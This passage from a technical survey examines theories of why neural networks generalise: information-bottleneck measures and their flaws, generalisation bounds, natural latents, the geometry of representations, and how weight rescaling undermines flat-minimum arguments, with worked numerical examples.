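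### What mutual information misses

A better estimator can't solve the underlying problem, because in many networks the true value never changes. The mutual information between input and summary is

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X),

where H(T) is the entropy of T, the average number of bits needed to specify it, and H(T|X) is the entropy that remains once we know X. In a network without randomness, H(T|X) = 0, so the information is simply H(T). This has its maximum value whenever every photograph produces different activity. It makes no difference whether the layer has arranged the photographs by shape or assigned them arbitrary codes, as the memorising network does.

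This is normal for neurons whose output always rises with their input, such as tanh neurons. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that a network of such neurons gives different activity to different inputs for almost every choice of weights, even if the later layers have fewer neurons. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves that, for almost all weights in a broad class of networks, the network keeps infinite information about a continuous input. ReLU networks can lose information, since a ReLU maps every negative input to zero.

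Even where the amount of information a layer keeps is finite and changes, it doesn't depend on how the layer arranges that information. Suppose a layer places 512 photographs of cubes at positions 1 to 512 on a line and 512 photographs of spheres at positions 513 to 1,024. A single threshold separates the two shapes. If we shuffle the positions at random, the layer has exactly as much information about the photograph and the label as before, but separating the shapes now takes about 512 thresholds. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the bottleneck objective can't ensure that a representation is simple to use or robust to noise. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had acknowledged a version of this problem in their paper and proposed adding noise to solve it.

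Adding noise only for the analysis creates a new difficulty. The information then changes under the same rescaling of weights that distorts the n-cut. Saxe and colleagues consider a network that multiplies its input by w₁/c and then by cw₂, so that c has no effect on the output. With added noise of variance σ² and a standard normal input, the information in the middle is

½ log₂(1 + w₁²/(c²σ²)).

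With w₁ = σ = 1, this is 0.5 bits when c = 1 and about 0.007 bits when c = 10. A measure of abstraction should not depend on the choice of c. Rescaling causes the same problem for measures of flatness, as later sections discuss.

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided this by making the noise part of the network, so that the later layers receive a noisy signal. A small amount of noise barely changed the number of errors on handwritten digits. The information was now finite, and its changes followed the clustering of the activity. For example, four equally likely inputs with clearly separate outputs give 2 bits, but only 0.81 bits remain if three of the outputs move so close together that the noise hides the difference. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned measurements had also reflected clustering, and they give further evidence that compression may not cause generalisation.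 Clustering is a geometric property, and the next section covers geometric definitions of abstraction.

More recent work studies networks in which the information is finite for other reasons. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the information is finite in networks with continuous dropout, which randomly rescales the activity. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose neurons have only two possible outputs, so there are no bins to choose. It concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation.

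### A bound that also counts the encoder

None of this excludes a theorem in which low information guarantees a small generalisation gap, the difference between population loss and training loss. An earlier conjecture stated that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

√[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. With 1 bit of information, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap would be less than 2 percentage points.

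The conjecture is false when the network learns its summary from the same examples. Suppose half of all photographs have the label 1 and half have the label 0. The encoder, the part of the network that computes the summary, could memorise which training photographs have the label 1, output 1 for those, and output 0 for every other photograph. This summary has at most 1 bit of information about the input and predicts every training label correctly. But if there are far more photographs than training examples, it is wrong on about half of the new ones.

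Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the conjecture by adding a second kind of information. With the less important terms left out, their bound on the gap grows as

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n].

The first term is the information the summary contains about the input beyond what the label reveals. If the label is the shape, this term is 0 for a summary that records only the shape and 3.32 bits for one that also records the colour. The second term is the information that the encoder φ reveals about the training set S. For the memorising encoder above, the first term is almost 0, but the second is large because the encoder stores more than one bit for every training example. Its bound is therefore too large to be useful, which is the right result.

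The first term comes from the argument for a fixed encoder, where nearly all summaries that occur with a given label belong to a set of roughly 2^I(X;T|Y) typical values. The rest of the network only has to learn what to do with each of these values, and the bound depends on the logarithm of their number. The second term is needed because training chooses the encoder from many candidates. Kawaguchi and colleagues show that the chosen encoder almost always belongs to a set of about 2^I(φ;S) encoders, and they require the guarantee to hold for all of them at once.

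The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones, that the loss is bounded, and that there are finitely many possible inputs and encoders. A digital computer meets the last condition. For continuous inputs, the bound holds for any choice of bins, but with an added term equal to twice the largest change in loss that the binning can cause. Coarser bins lower the measured information but increase this term, so choosing convenient bins is not enough to make the bound small.

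Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, raise a serious objection about the terms left out of the short formula. Kawaguchi and colleagues treat these terms as roughly constant when n is large, but one of them contains the entropies H(T|X,Y) and H(φ|S). Adding these to the two information terms gives H(T|Y) + H(φ), so the bound depends on the total entropy of the summary and the encoder. H(T|X,Y) is zero in a network without randomness, but H(φ|S) matters when training starts from random weights. If a million 32-bit weights keep most of their initial randomness, H(φ) can be around 32 million bits, and the bound is useless without tens of millions of examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues also argue that another term treated as constant may grow exponentially with H(T|Y), which would bring back the exponential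 that the theorem was meant to remove.

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the main terms on 540 image classifiers that varied in architecture, training data and other settings. The combined measure, taken at the layer where it was smallest, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the gap in loss. Information about the input beyond the label, averaged over the layers, reached 0.85 without the encoder term, which alone reached 0.54. The combined measure had a clearer advantage in linear correlation, at 0.85 compared with 0.72 for the best measure that used only the summary. These correlations are strong, but the researchers had to add noise to estimate the information, and a correlation across networks doesn't show that reducing the information would reduce the gap. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to improve generalisation, but not a necessary one.

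Sefidgaran and colleagues replace mutual information with the length of a joint description of the summaries of the training and test examples. For K classes, they bound the expected gap by

2√[(2L + K + 2)/n],

where L is this length in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits. The bound holds for any decoder, the part of the network that turns summaries into answers. It stays finite for continuous networks without randomness, and it allows for small errors in the description, so tightly clustered summaries count as short. But the description must be very short for the guarantee to be strong. With ten classes and 10,000 examples, a length of 100 units still allows a gap of 29 percentage points.

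### Summaries that two models must share

The bottleneck needs someone to specify the label. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a summary without one, by asking what two parts of the data have in common. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same object, each with its own lighting and background. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain the data without observing it directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

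- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- **Redundancy:** each photograph determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

If the photographs share only shape and colour, and both are always visible, the pair (shape, colour) is a natural latent. Shape alone is redundant but does not mediate, because the photographs also share a colour. Shape, colour and the background of the first photograph together mediate but are not redundant, because that background cannot be determined from the second photograph. In the approximate version, each of these quantities can be up to a small number of bits, ε, instead of zero.

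The central theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let Λ mediate and Λ′ be redundant. Once we fix Λ, the two photographs are independent, but each still determines Λ′. If Λ′ could still take more than one value, we could learn its value from the first photograph, which would give us information about the second. That contradicts independence, so Λ′ can have only one value once Λ is fixed.

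The approximate version follows from the standard rules for entropy:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X₁)

≤ I(Λ′,X₂;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁)

= I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ,X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁)

≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂) + H(Λ′|X₁).

The second line holds because including X₂ can't reduce the information about X₁, and knowing Λ as well as X₁ can't increase the uncertainty about Λ′. The last line holds because the information one variable shares with another can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about it. If the mediation error is at most ε₁ and each redundancy error at most ε₂, the uncertainty about Λ′ is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂.

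Suppose that two people, Alice and Bob, have models that make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each model has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, the theorem implies that it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob chose, so Alice's concept can be translated into Bob's terms. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same up to relabelling.

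Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if hers is natural. X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since nothing about X₁ remains unknown once we have it, and so does X₂. Bob could therefore use either photograph as his latent. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent has to be a function of each photograph, which is the redundancy condition.

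The two definitions agree when we treat the second photograph as the label for the first. An exact natural latent keeps everything in X₁ that helps to predict X₂. Any other summary of X₁ that does this also mediates between the photographs, and so determines the natural latent. The natural latent is therefore the smallest summary of X₁ that loses nothing about the label, which is what the bottleneck is designed to find when β is large. A bottleneck solution exists for any data, but an exact natural latent exists only if each photograph determines the same quantity and the photographs are independent given that quantity.

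### A coin in two batches

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the main theorem with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias mediates exactly. Let Λ′ be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly, and the second almost does, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. This is small because the second batch leaves real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5, which has a probability of about 6 per cent.

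If the same error is used for both redundancy conditions, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Keeping the two errors separate improves the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

The majority is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate. If we know only that both batches had more heads than tails, learning that the first had 900 heads still changes what we expect from the second. The bias seems a better candidate, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a theorem, that the bias of a die is approximately natural over two batches of rolls. But the exact bias is not redundant, since no finite number of flips reveals every decimal place. We could try to fix this by dividing the possible biases into equal ranges and using the range that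 contains the bias as the latent. For two batches of 1,000 coin flips, which share about 3.9 bits of information, the errors are approximately as follows.

| Number of ranges | Uncertainty about the range after one batch | Information the batches still share, given the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| 16 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 100 | 2.3 bits | 0.01 bits |

In no row of the table are both errors small. With 16 ranges, the theorem guarantees only that an exact mediator determines Alice's range to within about 1 bit, out of 4. Longer batches don't make both errors small. With 100,000 flips in each batch and 16 ranges, the uncertainty falls to 0.05 bits, but the batches still share 3.3 bits beyond the range, because they now agree on much finer detail about the bias. The theorem remains correct, but its approximate conditions are harder to meet than the intuitive examples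 suggest.

### From agreement to generalisation

The theorems about natural latents compare models that already make the same predictions, and they do not limit how wrong those predictions can be. Alice's and Bob's models could share a natural latent and make the same errors. The theorems' conditions do not involve the number of training examples.

To reach a claim about generalisation, we must also assume that the right answer depends on the input only through the natural latent, and that the network has learned to compute that latent. The network then only has to learn the right answer for each value of the latent. If the latent has k equally common values, the chance that a new example has a value that did not appear among n labelled examples is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For the 100 combinations of shape and colour, 459 labelled examples bring this chance below 1 per cent, however many pixels the photographs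 have.

A natural latent can omit information that a task needs or include information that is irrelevant to it. For example, it leaves out the lighting of a photograph, which a learner needs in order to judge whether the photograph is brightly lit. If the task depends only on shape, the natural latent still includes colour, and the learner needs 459 examples, compared with 44 using a summary of the shape alone. A network trained to name shapes may well drop colour. Its summary would then no longer mediate between the photographs, although it would be a better abstraction for the task.

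The claim about learning has less support. Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that a system which predicts one part of the data from another through a narrow channel should tend to represent the natural latent, because this is the smallest latent that mediates between the two parts. A proof would have to show that training on a limited number of examples finds the latent, and the memorising encoder shows that a narrow channel does not ensure this.

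Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner made a similar criticism of Wentworth's earlier work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023). They distinguished the hypothesis that many different learning systems come to use similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions. They objected that the theorems did not show that real learning systems acquire such abstractions, that the theorems did not cover approximate cases, and that the research programme had produced few experiments. The 2025 theorems partly address the second objection because they include explicit error bounds. They do not address the first, because they assume that each model has a mediating latent rather than deriving it from training.

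Wentworth and Lorell cite three kinds of evidence that different systems converge: interpretable features in neural networks, the success of merging separately trained models, and work by Huh and colleagues on similarities between the representations in different networks. This evidence fits the idea that networks find common abstractions, but similar representations need not be natural latents, since two networks could resemble each other because they have similar architectures or training data. A direct test would take a layer's activity as the latent and measure both errors: how much information two parts of the input still share once the activity is known, and how uncertain the activity remains given each part alone. It would then check whether networks with smaller errors also do better on new examples.

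## When does the geometry of a representation carry a rule to new conditions?

Neuroscientists and some machine-learning researchers define abstraction by geometry. They treat a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and call a representation abstract if a linear rule learned in some conditions also works in others. A linear rule compares a weighted sum of the activities with a threshold. They use geometry because shuffling which photograph gets which point can make such a rule fail, even though it leaves the layer's mutual information unchanged.

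Cross-condition generalisation performance directly measures whether a rule carries over to new conditions. For example, we could fit a linear rule that separates the network's representations of cubes and spheres using only red objects, then test it on blue ones. The network may have trained on the blue objects even though the rule was fitted without them, so a high score is weaker evidence of generalisation than success on combinations that the network was not trained on.

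### Squares and separate axes

A second measure, the parallelism score, describes how the points are arranged. Let r be the average activity in a condition. Among red objects, changing the shape from sphere to cube moves the activity by

Δ_red = r(red cube) − r(red sphere),

and Δ_blue is the same difference for blue objects. The parallelism score for shape is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. With more variables, the score is an average over all such pairs of vectors. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues used it in their 2020 study of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, *The geometry of abstraction in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*.

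The table compares three layouts of four conditions. The rule uses Δ_red as its weights and puts the threshold halfway between red cubes and red spheres.

| Layout | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere | Cosine for shape | The red rule applied to blue objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | Gets both right |
| Separate axes | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | Can't tell them apart |
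| Slanted | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | Calls both cubes |

On the square, each object's activity is the sum of a shape part and a colour part. Vision models developed this geometry when their training covered more combinations. On separate axes, the rule puts weight only on two neurons that are silent for blue objects. Another linear rule does sort all four objects by shape, so being able to decode shape doesn't distinguish the two layouts. Separate axes have the advantage that linear rules can divide the four objects into two groups in all seven possible ways, including the exclusive-or split, which no linear rule can make on the square.

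A parallelism score of 1 does not guarantee transfer. In the slanted layout, transfer fails despite this score because changing the colour moves the activity a long way in the direction that the rule uses for shape. A score of 1 isn't necessary either. Without noise, any positive cosine is enough if changing the colour doesn't move the activity in that direction.

### Why training can produce a square

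Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, found that feedforward networks develop abstract representations when they learn several tasks through supervised or reinforcement learning. With these representations, the networks could learn new tasks from few examples. *Disentangling representations through multitask learning* applies the same approach to recurrent networks and transformers that make several decisions at once from noisy evidence.

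Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, proved that the best solutions to such problems are abstract under certain conditions. Their network has one hidden layer and is trained to output several two-valued labels, such as shape and colour. The loss is the squared error plus a small penalty on squared weights and biases. All combinations of labels are equally common, and the inputs are either "whitened" (here, equally strong and uncorrelated with each other) or more closely aligned with the labels than whitened inputs are. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs and there are at least two per label, every parameter setting with the lowest possible loss has a parallelism score of 1.

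This is surprising for whitened inputs, because they start on separate axes. A small calculation shows how the weight penalty changes this arrangement. With one input for each combination of shape and colour, we can compare two hidden layers. The first has one neuron per combination. The second has one neuron each for cubes, spheres, red and blue, so each neuron responds to two inputs. To report both labels exactly, as 1 or −1, the first network needs squared weights and biases that sum to at least 10.1, while the second needs at least 8.8. The weight penalty therefore favours the second network, whose hidden layer places the four combinations at the corners of a square.

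With one input per combination of shape and colour, the only other pattern that could vary across the inputs is exclusive-or, and the theorem requires this pattern to be no stronger than shape or colour. In the small calculation, the layer with one neuron per combination becomes the more efficient of the two once exclusive-or contributes more than five times as much variance to the inputs as shape or colour does.

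The theorem describes the best parameter settings but not how training reaches them. In simulations, however, gradient descent did reach a score near 1. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues prove only that an abstract solution is a local minimum. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) gives exact solutions for the training dynamics.

A more serious limit for generalisation is that the theorem doesn't require the labels to be related to the inputs. Suppose someone whitens the photographs and assigns their shape and colour labels at random, in equal numbers. The theorem still applies, so the best network has a parallelism score of 1 on its training photographs, even though it can only have memorised their labels. A high score is evidence of generalisation only if researchers calculate it on new photographs.

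### Do modules and abstraction go together?

Wang and colleagues show that a network can form abstractions without dividing its neurons into modules. With ReLU neurons, each active neuron in the best network responds to a single label, so the neurons form modules. With tanh neurons, a very wide network has the same abstract geometry, but one neuron can respond to a mixture of labels. The labels still have separate directions, so the tanh network is modular only if we define modules by directions instead of neurons.

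The converse, that modular networks form abstractions, is harder to judge. Johnston and Fusi (2024), in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, studied networks in which modules develop during training. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for cubes in one context and for spheres in another. This is the exclusive-or of shape and context, so no linear rule can compute the answer from a representation that gives each variable its own direction. A network could solve the task in three ways. It could use a separate group of neurons for each context, with each group silent in the other context. It could use the same neurons in both contexts but keep the activity for each context in its own set of directions. Or it could use an unstructured representation that mixes all the variables.

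Johnston and Fusi trained networks with one hidden layer on 1 to 20 tasks in each of two contexts. Regardless of the number of tasks, separate groups of neurons emerged only when the input was low-dimensional, with each variable along its own direction. When each input neuron instead responded to a particular combination of variables, no such groups formed. These networks developed separate directions if they learned enough tasks, but were unstructured if they learned only a few.

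Johnston and Fusi attribute the modules to a race between solutions, like the one that Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen analysed. Most inputs in the experiment combined an unmixed part with a mixed part. Johnston and Fusi also trained networks on each part alone to compare learning speeds, and found that modules began to fade at the point where networks learned faster from the mixed part. Adding irrelevant variables slowed learning from the mixed part, so modules persisted even when the inputs were more strongly mixed. The number of tasks also matters, because dividing the stimuli by context makes every task solvable, while each new task rules out some of the other divisions.

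Abstraction had different causes from modularity, and neither property guaranteed the other. Within a context, cross-condition generalisation depended mainly on the number of tasks and hardly at all on the input geometry. A network with low-dimensional inputs and one task developed modules, but its activity within each context mostly reflected that task rather than the other variables. Networks with fairly mixed inputs and several tasks generalised well across conditions before they had specialised by context.

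The abstract of *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026) states that modularity yields abstract representations. The 2024 measurements support a narrower claim, that modules for different contexts are compatible with abstraction within each context. Such modules work against abstraction across contexts. If shape changes the activity of one group of neurons in the first context and a separate group in the second, the two difference vectors have a cosine of 0, and a rule learned in one context can't sort shapes in the other. This separation is useful when the contexts require different answers but harmful when they share a rule.

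It matters whether a condition was missing only when the rule was fitted or also when the network was trained. In a further experiment, Johnston and Fusi held one irrelevant variable fixed while training the network, and then changed it. Success depended mainly on the input geometry and hardly on the number of tasks, the reverse of the pattern for rules fitted to an already trained network. Good cross-condition generalisation within the training conditions therefore doesn't imply that the network will generalise to conditions outside them.

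The modular networks learned a third context faster when it used the same rules as one of the first two. When its rules were unrelated to the old ones, networks with unstructured representations tended to learn faster.

The type of training also affects the geometry. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* compares "rich" learning, which changes a network's features, with "lazy" learning, which leaves them mostly unchanged. In the paper's convolutional networks, rich learning produced perpendicular representations of the tasks in the middle layers and parallel ones in the deep layers, while lazy learning produced neither.

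Finding separate sets of directions doesn't prove that they serve different tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses a stricter test on recurrent networks of 256 neurons. It removes the activity in each set of directions in turn, and counts the sets as modules only if removing each one harms performance on its own task more than on the other task.

### Predicting error from four quantities

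Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula for how well a simple readout learns new tasks. Each stimulus has a list of underlying variables, such as size and position, and produces a pattern of activity. A task sorts the stimuli by whether some weighted sum of the variables is positive. The readout learns from p labelled stimuli, and its weights are the difference between the average activity for the two answers. Averaged over tasks, its error on new stimuli is approximately

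E = (1/π) arctan √[π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1].

The four geometric quantities are:

- c, the neural–latent correlation, which measures how strongly the neurons vary with the variables, relative to the total variance of both.
- D, the neural dimension, which is the effective number of directions that the activity spans. It is 10 if ten directions have equal variance, and close to 1 if one direction dominates.
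- f, the signal–signal factorisation, which is 1 if independent variables have perpendicular directions with equal variance, and lower if the directions overlap or their variances differ.
- s, the signal–noise factorisation, which is higher when less of the noise lies along the directions that encode the variables.

The error falls as any of the four increases, but more examples shrink only the term containing c and D. Suppose that there is no noise and that 40 independent variables with equal variance each have their own direction. Then c = 1/40, D = 40 and f = 1, and the formula gives an error of 13.7 per cent after 300 examples and 4.6 per cent after 3,000. If f were 0.8, the error could never fall below 14.8 per cent. The slanted layout has a parallelism score of 1 despite its overlap, but the overlap reduces f to 0.52, which implies a minimum error of about 24 per cent.

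The best geometry changes with the amount of data. On average, tasks depend more on high-variance variables, so the best code for learning from a few examples concentrates on those. If two variables have variances of 4 and 1, the best code gives the higher-variance variable three times as much variance as the other when there is one example (p = 1), but only 1.06 times as much when there are 100.

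Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on artificial networks first. One set of networks had 40 underlying variables and learned 500 tasks. The formula's predictions closely matched the errors of readouts trained on 300 new tasks. They also tested it on a network that locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, which gives 24 coordinates. Here the predicted errors were slightly biased, but they accounted for nearly all the variation in error between layers, with an R² of 0.988.

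The animal recordings came from earlier experiments in which two monkeys viewed objects that varied in size, position and angle. Electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex, which processes visual information at a later stage. The formula predicted the readout errors accurately. Errors were lower in the inferior temporal cortex, where noise overlapped less with the directions that encode the variables.

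In eight rats learning a maze over eight sessions, the error in reading the rats' position and velocity from the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex accounted for about half the variation in their performance between sessions. The theory of the optimal code predicts that dimension rises and correlation falls during learning. This happened only after the fourth session. Before that, dimension fell and correlation rose. Wakhloo and colleagues suggest that the early representations were far from optimal. That is plausible, but the theory doesn't specify when a representation should come close enough to the optimum for the prediction to apply. In The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain's ability to generalize*, the neuroscientist Valeria Fascianelli considers it unclear whether the formula extends to more complex tasks. For example, when an animal has to find a hidden rule among many visual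 features, the dimension may shrink over time.

*How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026) describes the formula as a measure of how well knowledge transfers to new situations. That is broader than what Wakhloo and colleagues tested. They trained a new readout for each task and tested it on stimuli from the same source as the training stimuli, so the formula predicts how well a readout learns new tasks in familiar conditions. They leave test data with different statistics to future work.

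*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* comes closer to testing a familiar rule in new conditions. Blue and green indicated the two contexts in one set of stimuli, and pink and khaki indicated them in another. Early in learning, neurons' context preferences in the two sets were not significantly correlated (correlation −0.15). By the end, the correlation was 0.37, and a linear classifier fitted to one set could identify the context in the other.

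### Cause or restatement?

Geometry and generalisation are related in these results partly because their measures overlap. Cross-condition generalisation performance is itself a test of generalisation. The four quantities come from the same activity that determines the readout's error, so the formula's accuracy mainly confirms that its approximations are good. Researchers also need to know the underlying variables to calculate c, f and s, so they can't use the formula to discover which variables a network ought to represent.

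The minimum error set by f depends on the readout as much as on the representation. In the slanted layout, subtracting three times the second activity from the first gives 1 for both cubes and −1 for both spheres. A learner that sees all four objects can find this linear rule and make no errors, but a readout that only compares averages can't. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Wakhloo and colleagues found that their readout's errors correlated strongly with those of a more powerful linear classifier. They leave nonlinear readouts as an open problem.

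Rescaling a network's weights can also change a layer's geometry without changing how well the network generalises. Suppose one ReLU neuron responds to shape and another to colour, with equal variance, so that f = 1. The same rescaling that distorts the n-cut can make the first neuron's activity ten times as large without changing the network's outputs. But f then falls to 0.51, and the minimum error in the formula rises from zero to about 25 per cent. A new readout that compares average activities would do worse on many tasks, but the original network would generalise exactly as well as before. So f can't explain the network's own generalisation unless something else, such as the weight penalty in Wang and colleagues' theorem, fixes the scale of its neurons.

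## Why might a flat minimum generalise, and how does rescaling weigh against it?

Rescaling changes how sharp a minimum is. This is a problem for the two classical arguments that flat minima generalise, one based on the number of bits needed to write a network down and the other on how much noise its weights can tolerate.

### Fewer digits for each weight

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error barely changes. In such a region we can round the weights without much effect on the outputs, so we need fewer digits to store them. If weight j can move by Δⱼ in either direction, the number of bits needed is, up to a constant,

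−Σⱼ log₂ Δⱼ.

Halving the tolerance of one weight therefore costs one more bit.

The counting argument used earlier for small networks also gives a better guarantee for networks that can be described in fewer bits. Suppose a network for a yes-or-no task has 1,000 weights between −8 and 8. If every weight has a tolerance of 0.5, each takes 4 bits to describe. If the tolerance is 1,024 times smaller, each takes 14 bits. A rounded network that fits all its training examples then needs about 54,000 examples in the first case and 189,000 in the second to guarantee an error rate below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee extends to the original network only if rounding also leaves the answers to new inputs unchanged, but in practice Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured the tolerances on the training inputs.

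Their own justification is Bayesian and assumes a suitable prior belief about which functions are likely, as well as noise in the data that averages zero and is more often small than large. They also built a training method that searches for large tolerances, and tested it on 200 noisy points in a plane, where the network had to decide which side of a line each point came from. The lowest possible error rate was 9.27 per cent. Ten ordinarily trained networks exceeded this by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, and ten trained with the new method exceeded it by at most 0.25. The new method also switched off the irrelevant input and all but one hidden neuron, so the improvement could come from the smaller network rather than from flatness itself.

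### Averaging over noisy copies

The second argument uses a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Choose a distribution P over the weights before seeing the training data, and another distribution Q afterwards. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average population loss under Q ≤ average training loss under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))].

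KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. Suppose P adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to some starting weights w₀, and Q adds the same noise to the trained weights w. Then, as *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) sets out,

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

For a squared distance of 100, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, setting σ = 0.1 gives a divergence of 5,000 and a square root of about 0.22. The noisy network's error rate is therefore at most about 22 percentage points above its rate on the training set. With σ = 0.01, the divergence is 500,000 and the square root is about 2.2, which gives no useful limit because an error rate can't exceed 1.

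The flatter the minimum, the more noise we can add to the weights for a given rise in training loss. Noise with standard deviation σ raises the loss by about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian. If we accept a rise of 0.05, we can use σ = 0.1 at a minimum with a trace of 10, but only σ = 0.01 at one with a trace of 1,000.

The bound also depends on how far the weights end up from their starting values, w₀. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) stress in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* that sharpness can't guarantee generalisation without control on the size of the weights. Weights ten times further from w₀ must tolerate ten times as much noise to get the same guarantee. A proof in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) treats this distance as a constant and concludes that flatter minima generalise better. The comparison is fair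 only between minima at the same distance from w₀. Even then, it compares upper limits on the error, and the minimum with the lower limit may still have the higher error.

The bound also applies to the average over noisy copies, not to the trained network, as *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) close this gap by assuming that noise doesn't lower the population loss. They expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for every setting of the weights. Their bound motivates a training method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, but it is far too loose to guarantee that those weights generalise. With a million weights whose squared length is 100, 50,000 examples and a neighbourhood radius of 0.05 (a good default, they found),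 the penalty is about 15.

### The same function at a sharper minimum

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that rescaling can make a minimum as sharp as we like. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. With one training example, whose input and answer are both 1, the loss is

½(ab − 1)².

Every setting with ab = 1 is a minimum, and its Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², so the trace is a² + b². The trace is 2 at a = b = 1 and 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both networks return their input unchanged, so they make the same predictions on every new example.

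Rescaling also changes sharpness when it is measured by the worst nearby loss instead of the trace. Within a distance of 0.1 from a = b = 1, the loss rises to at most about 0.01. Moving the same distance from a = 10 and b = 0.1 can double b, which raises the loss to 0.5.

Volume fails in the opposite way, by making all minima equally flat. Suppose we accept any positive a and b for which ab is within t of 1. For each a, the acceptable values of b cover a range of 2t/a. The area between a = 1 and a = 10 is therefore 2t ln 10, or about 4.6t, and each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, unless one of its layers has only zero weights. The learning coefficient, which a later section covers, avoids the problem by measuring how fast the volume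 of a bounded region shrinks.

Rescaling can sharpen a minimum in many directions at once. Suppose the Hessian of a deep ReLU network has r nonzero eigenvalues at a minimum, and the network's smallest layer has k weights. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for any chosen value, rescaling can give a network that computes the same function but has at least r − k Hessian eigenvalues above that value. With r = 500 and k = 100, rescaling can sharpen the minimum in at least 400 directions.

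The counterexample shows that a network can generalise without lying at a flat minimum. It leaves open whether a sufficiently flat minimum guarantees generalisation, because rescaling can raise the trace without limit but can't lower it below a floor, which is 2 in the example. The next section covers whether the flattest solutions do generalise.

Both classical arguments remain valid under rescaling, but each gives different guarantees for the same function. Suppose P is centred on zero. Moving from a = b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 makes the squared distance about 50 times as large and the tolerable σ² about 50 times as small, so the divergence grows by a factor of about 2,500. Both bounds are true, but the second is much weaker. Description length also depends on the scaling. If a neuron has ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing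 one doubles ten tolerances and halves one. This shortens the description by nine bits without changing the function, provided the doubled weights stay within the permitted range. A long description or a sharp minimum may therefore mean only that we have chosen a poor set of weights to represent a simple function.

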